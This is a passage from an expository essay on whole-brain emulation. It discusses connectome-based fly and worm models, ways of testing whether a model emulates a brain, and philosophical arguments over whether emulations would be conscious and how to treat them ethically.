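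Brunton and colleagues built a network from the worm's connectome, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on neurotransmitters, as in the Shiu model. Its neurons had graded activity instead of spikes, because most worm neurons don't spike. The simulated fly had 148 sensors for the positions and movements of its legs and body. The researchers fed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, regardless of whether a neuron normally responds to touch or to chemicals. A decoder, which was an artificial neural network, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The researchers trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, which adjusted it until the legs followed the recorded movements of real walking flies. They did not train the worm network or its sensory connections.

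The result walked very realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination like a fly's. Brunton and colleagues call it scientifically meaningless and say it is not an emulation because, in their view, an emulation has to preserve the biological meaning of its components.

In the roadmap's formal definition, the worm network supplies the state X and most of the update rule F, and the decoder is the output rule G. All the learning took place in G, and a match due to G doesn't count, so the definition excludes the sphinx even without an argument about biological meaning. The 2025 checklist is less decisive. The network has every neuron of a worm and a real connectome, so an inspector who looked only at its components might judge it close to a minimal emulation of a worm's nervous system, even though it controls a six-legged walking body.

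The journal eLife published the paper with an editorial assessment and three reviews. The editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but they wanted more extensive analyses, a better description of the methods and more discussion of why brain modelling is hard. Brunton and colleagues assert that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's "equally well", but they did not test this, and the first reviewer asked them to. The other two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm-generating circuit in the worm, in which case the model would not be wholly meaningless. A worm's network might also do worse at tasks such as visual navigation.

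The sphinx also differs from Eon's system. Eon's engineers used a model of a fly's brain, linked it to the body through neurons with known roles, and did not train a decoder on its activity. The sphinx shows that lifelike walking does not imply a lifelike brain, which is enough to undermine the impression the video gave, but it does not measure how much Eon's brain model contributed.

### The male fly connectome

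In September 2026 the Janelia research campus and Google Research released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. It includes the ventral nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked, so a modeller can follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons. Within days, hobbyists had connected simulations of it to Minecraft, Doom, the rhythm game Beat Saber and a robot.

Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said the model was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, as Brunton and colleagues did with the worm, or adjusted the connectome's own parameters until the fly performed.

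One of the more careful projects, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), runs all 166,700 neurons with Shiu's parameters. A webcam provides the vision, and the activity of the leg motor neurons drives a small walking machine whose motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance. According to the project's documentation, the Doom system and the similar Fly64 lack this feedback. But the rig reduces the motor neurons' activity to two speeds, one for the left side and one for the right, so the machine's mechanism still does the stepping. Including the nerve cord in the model helps little because the rig discards most of the nerve cord's output.

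### Swapping the brain

One of the sphinx's reviewers asked how the researchers could have recognised that the model was useless if they had not known this from the start. They could begin by writing down which model states correspond to which brain states. The sphinx fails this step because nobody can say which fly neuron a given worm neuron represents. A model built from a fly's connectome would pass this step but need further tests.

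The easiest test is to replace the brain model and see whether the behaviour changes. The replacement might be a random network, or the same connectome with its connections shuffled so that each neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs. For Eon's fly, three rules might be enough: groom when dusty, eat on touching sugar, and otherwise head for food. If the fly still behaved in much the same way, its behaviour would be no evidence that the connectome model emulates a fly's brain. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) also recommend using surrogate models as a reference point for comparison.

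The sphinx's decoder was trained on the worm's network, so it would probably fail with any other network until someone retrained it. A fair comparison with a random network should therefore give the decoder the same amount of training on that network.

Even a fair swap of the wiring is a better test of the demonstration than of the brain model. If the behaviour stays the same, the brain model could still be perfect, because the body may not be using it. If the behaviour gets worse, the wiring matters to it, but the rest of the model may still be wrong.

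### Comparing activity with recordings

The Carboncopies Foundation would validate an emulation by how closely it matches a real brain, rather than by how well it performs. An emulated fly that reaches food faster than a real one is not a better emulation for that reason. Its neurons should fire in the patterns and rhythms of a living fly's, including when it has no task to do. Among other checks, the foundation suggests testing the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which the active spot moves round as the fly turns.

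Linssen and Koene note that there is no simple way to compare two systems with so many variables. They propose using several measures, including how often neurons fire, the intervals between their spikes, how correlated or synchronised their activity is, and how the network responds to stimuli. The software can also introduce errors. If a simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons can fall into a false synchrony, which gradually disappears as the steps get shorter. Rerunning the model with a shorter step is an easy way to detect this.

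The main weakness of this test is the limited recordings available. When the 2025 report appeared, nobody had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best coverage was about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*. The usual method, calcium imaging, takes 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to show individual spikes in many neurons. A model could therefore match the recordings and still get the spikes wrong. Researchers also very rarely have wiring and activity data from the same animal, so a mismatch may reflect a difference between two animals rather than a fault in the model.

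A good match also doesn't prove that the model has the right mechanism. Schons describes a benchmark in which models forecast the activity of more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons. The first entrants included general time-series models and video predictors, which can forecast activity without representing any synapses.

### Perturbing both systems

Interventions separate causes from correlations better than observing undisturbed activity does. Researchers can silence a neuron in the animal using optogenetics, in which light switches genetically modified neurons on or off. They then silence the corresponding neuron in the model and check whether the same effects follow. An emulation should predict the result correctly because it has the same causes as the brain, whereas a model that has learned only from undisturbed activity has little basis for predicting it.

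No laboratory can try every intervention. Silencing one neuron may show no effect if another can perform the same function, so pairs need testing too, and a brain of 140,000 neurons has nearly ten billion pairs. Flies also respond differently to the same stimulus depending on hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience, as Eon Systems points out. A model without these internal states might match the results of every intervention in well-fed flies but fail in starved ones, so the tests need to cover the conditions in which people intend to use the model.

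### Trying novel situations

The language model with the diary and the Beat Saber fly both perform poorly outside their training material. Testers can check for this by comparing the original and the model in situations that were not used to build the model. For human emulations, Linssen and Koene suggest standard tests of memory, planning, language and motor skill, along with questions about personal memories. A higher score is not necessarily better, since an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

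Questions about personal memories are important because general tests can miss memory loss. Linssen and Koene cite signs that the reconstructed wiring of a fly larva's brain is missing some synapses. They warn that similar omissions in a human scan could erase or distort memories, and an emulation could lose many memories and still do well on a maze or vocabulary test.

A more basic limit is that behavioural tests check only outputs. The counter that stored every input and counted only when asked would pass any number of them, because its outputs are always right. Only inspecting its internal states would show that it works differently. Failing a test can also be ambiguous, because a good brain model may behave badly if it has a poor body or crude senses.

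Linssen and Koene conclude that even a comprehensive battery of tests is "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging an emulation's fidelity. Specialists have not agreed on which tests it should contain or what scores would be adequate. Linssen and Koene also expect that being uploaded would change a person's needs, goals and personality, so they suggest running the first battery immediately after the upload, before such changes become hard to tell apart from errors in the model.

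## What the distinction shows about emulated minds

Even if a model passed every test of its activity and behaviour, it could still be unclear whether it has experiences. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, success up to criterion 6a, which requires filling a social role such as a job, does not appear to depend on strong metaphysical assumptions. Criterion 6b assumes multiple realizability, the view that physically different systems can have the same mental state.

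Much of the economic interest in emulation requires only 6a. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of emulated workers, or "ems", defines a whole brain emulation as a device with the same input-output behaviour as its source brain. Employers could select, train and monitor ems as they do people, whose motivations they can't know to be real either. Hanson's definition drops the condition on internal causes, so a perfect simulation would satisfy it. The definition is adequate for asking whether ems can do the work, but the internal causes may matter a great deal to whether ems feel anything.

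Sandberg and Bostrom add that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. This is plausible for memories and skills, which people identify largely by what they enable someone to do. The evidence is weaker for consciousness. An em's report that it is conscious supports that conclusion only if a conscious em would be more likely to make the report than an unconscious one. But an accurate emulation of someone who would say she was conscious will say so too, so the report seems almost certain either way. Hanson likewise expects that ems would feel compelled to believe they were conscious and that everyone else would remain unsure.

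### Searle's fire and the reply to it

The philosopher John Searle made the classic objection to conscious software in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he argued that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a fire does not burn anything down, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

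Searle also considered brain emulation, in the "brain simulator" reply, where the program copies the actual neuron firings of a Chinese speaker. He replaced the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse. The water flows in the right sequence, but he thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the system copies the formal structure of the firings but leaves out the brain's causal properties, above all its power to produce mental states. He allowed that a machine with causal powers equal to the brain's could think.

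The distinction between emulation and simulation offers a reply to Searle's comparison. In a running emulation, the state that stands for one neuron's firing causes a change in the state that stands for the next neuron, so altering the first alters the second. The emulation therefore contains causes as well as describing them. Kanai and Ma (2026) develop this reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They accept that simulated water doesn't wet the computer, but note that it could still make a virtual body float. A simulated fire gives off no heat, whereas a simulated pocket calculator really does add. Whether Searle's comparison or the reply succeeds depends on whether consciousness is like heat or like addition.

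Spelled out, the argument for conscious emulations runs:

1. There is some resolution level L at which a system's causal organisation alone fixes whether it is conscious, and in what way.
2. An emulation of a brain at level L has the same causal organisation at that level as the brain.
3. The brain is conscious.
4. Therefore the emulation is conscious in the same way.

The distinction supplies premise 2, which would not hold for simulations in general. Premise 1 needs its own defence. It is a stronger claim than multiple realizability, since someone could believe that a brain of silicon neurons would be conscious and still deny that software could be.

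The level also has to be the same in both premises. *Is the mind a program?*, a forum post, distinguishes the claim that an arbitrarily faithful simulation of a brain would be conscious from the claim that a coarser one, small enough to run on a computer on Earth, would be. Someone who accepts premise 1 only at the molecular level has no reason to think a network of spiking point neurons is conscious.

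Real emulations will match the brain's organisation only approximately, so premise 1 must allow for small differences. Kanai and Ma assume that there is a constant k such that, if two systems' organisations differ by less than ε, their experiences differ by less than kε. If tiny physical differences could produce large differences in experience, that assumption would fail at the chosen level of detail, and the emulation would have to include more.

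### Replacing neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers made the best-known case for premise 1 in 1995 and 1996. According to his principle of organisational invariance, systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that respond to inputs exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour stays the same throughout. If she ends up with no experience, either her consciousness vanished at one particular replacement, which seems arbitrary, or it faded. If it faded, at some stage she saw a washed-out pink and sincerely reported a vivid red, although she was attentive and reasoning normally. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience.

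A second argument concerns experiences that change without fading. Suppose a silicon circuit would make a woman see blue where her neurons make her see red. Surgeons install it alongside those neurons, with a switch between them. Each time they flip the switch, the colour she sees when she looks at an apple changes, but she cannot notice. Noticing would affect what she thinks and says, and the two circuits have the same effects.

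These cases show that rejecting premise 1 has unwelcome consequences, though a critic can accept them. They don't cover ordinary software, because each chip is a separate physical device wired to its neighbours. To extend them to a conventional computer, we have to imagine one processor taking over the work of two chips, then three, until it does the work of all of them in turn. Chalmers's reasoning seems to apply at each stage of this merger too, since the woman would still notice nothing. But someone who thinks the physical layout matters can accept the silicon brain and object to the merger.

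In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that "sufficiently high-fidelity human brain emulations would be conscious", citing Chalmers for part of the argument. They also think a plausible theory of consciousness should help explain why people have the concept and talk about it.

That last requirement gives an em's testimony some weight after all. A language model trained on a diary may describe experiences because the diarist did, whereas an emulation would describe them because of the same organisation that makes the original person talk about hers. If the emulation has no experiences, that organisation can produce all the talk without them, and it is hard to see what consciousness contributes to the original's reports. A critic can consistently reply that experience accompanies the organisation in the brain but not in the computer,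 but then the accuracy of human reports about experience looks rather lucky.

### Biological theories and missing chemistry

*Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) asks whether uploading a connectome would reproduce a mind, and concludes that this depends partly on the theory of consciousness. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. On global workspace theory, a state is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so both allow an emulation to be conscious. Biological theories tie consciousness to particular features of neural hardware, such as the conversion of signals between electrical and chemical form.

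The philosopher Ned Block argues for a biological theory of consciousness using an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. If a cue given after the letters vanish tells them which row to report, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in all. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve but have access to only a few, so being conscious of something can't be the same as having it available to report. Even if he is right, the experiment doesn't show that the extra experience depends on living cells. The cue works because some trace of every row lasts for a moment, and a detailed emulation would contain that trace too.

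Mandelbaum also points to details that a connectome leaves out. It omits neuromodulators, which act on every neuron and synapse of the worm *C. elegans*, and drugs can make a person calm or excited, probably without changing any wiring. He concludes that defenders of emulation must either accept a biological theory or look for the mind's functional organisation below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. He claims only that the biological theory remains a live option, not that it is true.

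Hanson replies that in over thirty years of discussion, nearly everyone has expected the wiring alone to be insufficient. The roadmap supports him, since most participants in the 2007 workshop wanted at least some of the detail that Mandelbaum says is missing. Neuromodulators are therefore a reason to choose a finer level L, which requires more scanning and computing, but they do not contradict premise 1 as a biological theory would.

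Mandelbaum also doubts that unconscious uploads would be useful. Desiring something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and on many theories a creature without desires cannot have beliefs. Uploads without either would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate. Hanson answers that a device that behaved like the original would do the same job, whether its motives were real or fake. A commenter on his post objects that Mandelbaum was discussing an upload of the connectome alone, which would behave differently from the person. These points are compatible, since an upload that worked normally would meet criterion 6a even if it felt nothing. If an upload was too apathetic to work, it would fail 6a, and its makers would have to add whatever was missing.

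### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a more direct challenge, because it conflicts with premise 1 without requiring consciousness to be biological. Its proponents start from what they take to be the essential properties of experience and work out what a physical system must be like to have them. The system's parts must affect one another in a way that would be lost however the system was divided. The quantity φ measures this, and under IIT a system with φ = 0 is not conscious as a whole.

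In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the theory to a simple stored-program computer that simulates another system. A revised text of *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes their example, in which the target, PQRS, consists of four logic gates and has φ above zero. The computer has 117 gates and does everything PQRS does, but as a whole it has φ = 0. Some of its parts, such as the clock and memory registers, have φ above zero, but their causal structure would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without reproducing human experience.

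Even if the computer merely simulates PQRS, a true emulation might not reproduce its experience either, according to IIT. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three systems, each with three binary units, whose states correspond one-to-one and follow the same transitions. Each would therefore emulate the others under the roadmap's strict definition, but they differ in their causal structure and so, according to IIT, in experience.

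A counter that runs from 0 to 3 and back to 0 shows how this can happen. Here are two ways to store the count in a pair of binary units, a and b:

| Count | First version (a, b) | Second version (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the first version, the next a equals b, and the next b equals 1 − a, so each unit depends on the other. In the second, the next b equals 1 − b, and the next a equals a + b (modulo 2). There, b affects a, but a never affects b, so cutting the influence of a on b would remove nothing, and the pair as a whole has φ = 0. Relabelling the states turns either version into the other and preserves every transition, but it does not preserve which unit acts on which.

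A detailed brain emulation would also preserve the brain's causal structure, at least among its variables. If neuron 1 excites neuron 2, changing the variable for neuron 1 changes the variable for neuron 2. Proponents of IIT don't think this is enough for consciousness, because they count the causal powers of physical components. *Consciousness* (2014), an early statement of this position, calls a brain real and a simulation of one virtual, and recommends analysing the computer's transistors. Different hardware could change the verdict, since *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious.

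Kanai and Ma question the choice of components. They argue that the proper unit, from the system's own point of view, might be a combination of hardware elements. They also question IIT's exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious at only one scale. Without this postulate, a computer might be conscious at the scale of its emulated neurons, whether or not it was conscious at the scale of its transistors. They don't claim to have refuted the postulate.

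Critics also doubt that anyone could test IIT's conclusion. Engineers can, in principle, "unfold" a network with feedback loops into one without loops that gives the same outputs. Under IIT, the unfolded network has φ = 0, though it would make all the same reports. Albantakis (2025) replies in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that this argument ignores first-person experience, which healthy adults can use to validate their own reports. The theory would first have to explain human experience, and people could then apply it to machines. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual neuron replacement to argue against IIT, which again raises the question of how a person could lose her experience without noticing.

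### Simulating and duplicating a brain

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* proposes duplication as a stricter standard than emulation. It defines a simulation as sharing only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate also has the same relevant measurable properties and works by the same relevant causal processes. A laptop can simulate a forest fire by updating a grid of numbers. If students placed candles on a chessboard and lit them according to the same rules, the model would have real flames, but they would spread because the students lit each candle. A board of matches that set one another alight would be a duplicate.

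By this standard, a digital brain emulation is a simulation, however accurate it is. A biological duplicate would need, among other things, ion transport and synapses that respond to dopamine. A duplicate of only the brain's computations could be made of other materials, but it would still need physical quantities that rise and fall in proportion to the variables they represent. When a simulated synapse doubles in strength, a pattern of bits changes in the digital computer, but no voltage doubles. The memory cells for two connected neurons also don't interact any more directly than those for two unconnected ones. Analog chips that store each synaptic strength as a resistance come closer to such a duplicate.

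These differences matter for consciousness only if consciousness depends on them. The paper defines duplication relative to a model, so different artificial hearts can duplicate a heart in different respects. What counts as duplicating a conscious brain therefore depends on a theory of consciousness, which the definition doesn't provide.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a related objection to Chalmers. In a 2024 passage quoted in the duplication paper, she argues that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate", well beyond Chalmers's electronic substitutes. If she is right, the surgery may be impossible with ordinary chips. Software emulation could still be possible, because a simulated neuron only has to exchange simulated chemicals with its simulated neighbours. But defenders of emulation could no longer assume that a series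 of unnoticeable steps could turn a living brain into software.

Biological naturalism goes further. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* summarises it as the claim that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate, and cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Kanai and Ma reply that its defenders should identify what the living substrate does that another medium could not. That is a fair request. But people knew that breathing was necessary for life long before they knew what oxygen did, so a failure to identify what the substrate does would not show that it does nothing.

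### How the argument can become circular

If the "relevant properties" that an emulation must have include whatever consciousness requires, an emulation of a conscious brain is conscious by definition. But this definition cannot help anyone find out whether a model is conscious, because they would need to know that before they could tell whether the model was an emulation.

Kanai and Ma's central result shows how little a definition can prove. They assume that consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, and they define a realisation of a brain as a system with the same intrinsic organisation. A realisation therefore has the same conscious properties as the brain. They acknowledge that this follows "almost immediately from the definitions", and say the real dispute is over the assumption and what counts as the same organisation. When critics propose that metabolism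 or electromagnetic fields matter, Kanai and Ma add those features to the organisation that the machine must realise. The result still holds after each addition, but builders learn less from it about which machines would be conscious.

Searle's side has the same weakness. Searle holds that any mechanism able to produce mental states like understanding must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and says he means this to be trivial. Until someone identifies those powers independently, no one can use this claim to show that an emulation lacks them.

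Specifying in advance which properties an emulation must reproduce keeps claims about its consciousness from being circular. It could be false, for example, that an electrophysiological emulation that preserves one person's memories and skills would be conscious. Neuroscientists could establish that a model met this description without relying on a theory of consciousness, and philosophers could then debate whether meeting it was enough for consciousness.

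### Acting without an answer

Laboratories may have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone settles that argument. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which researchers should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A painful experiment that would be unacceptable on a mouse would then also be unacceptable on an emulated mouse. The reasoning is that tormenting a conscious program does serious harm, which is worse than wasting some effort to spare an unconscious one. Copying could increase that harm, since Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience.

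The precaution has drawbacks. Emulated animals could spare living ones from experiments, but strict rules would remove some of that benefit. Early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that people would have a duty to look after them, and researchers might not be allowed to switch them off. It is also unclear whether storing them until a better version was possible would be acceptable.

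The principle also needs a clear scope. If it covers only models that their makers call emulations, a laboratory can avoid it by calling its model a simulation. But extending it to every model with some brain-like structure would protect a network of uniform point neurons as fully as an emulated person. It would be more sensible to scale the protection to the probability and likely extent of experience, though there is no agreed way to estimate either.

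Uncertainty about whether emulations are conscious is a reason to treat existing ones well, but it is also a reason not to risk one's life by being uploaded. Scanning would most likely destroy the original brain, so the dangerous mistake for someone deciding whether to be uploaded is to assume that the emulation will be conscious when it won't.
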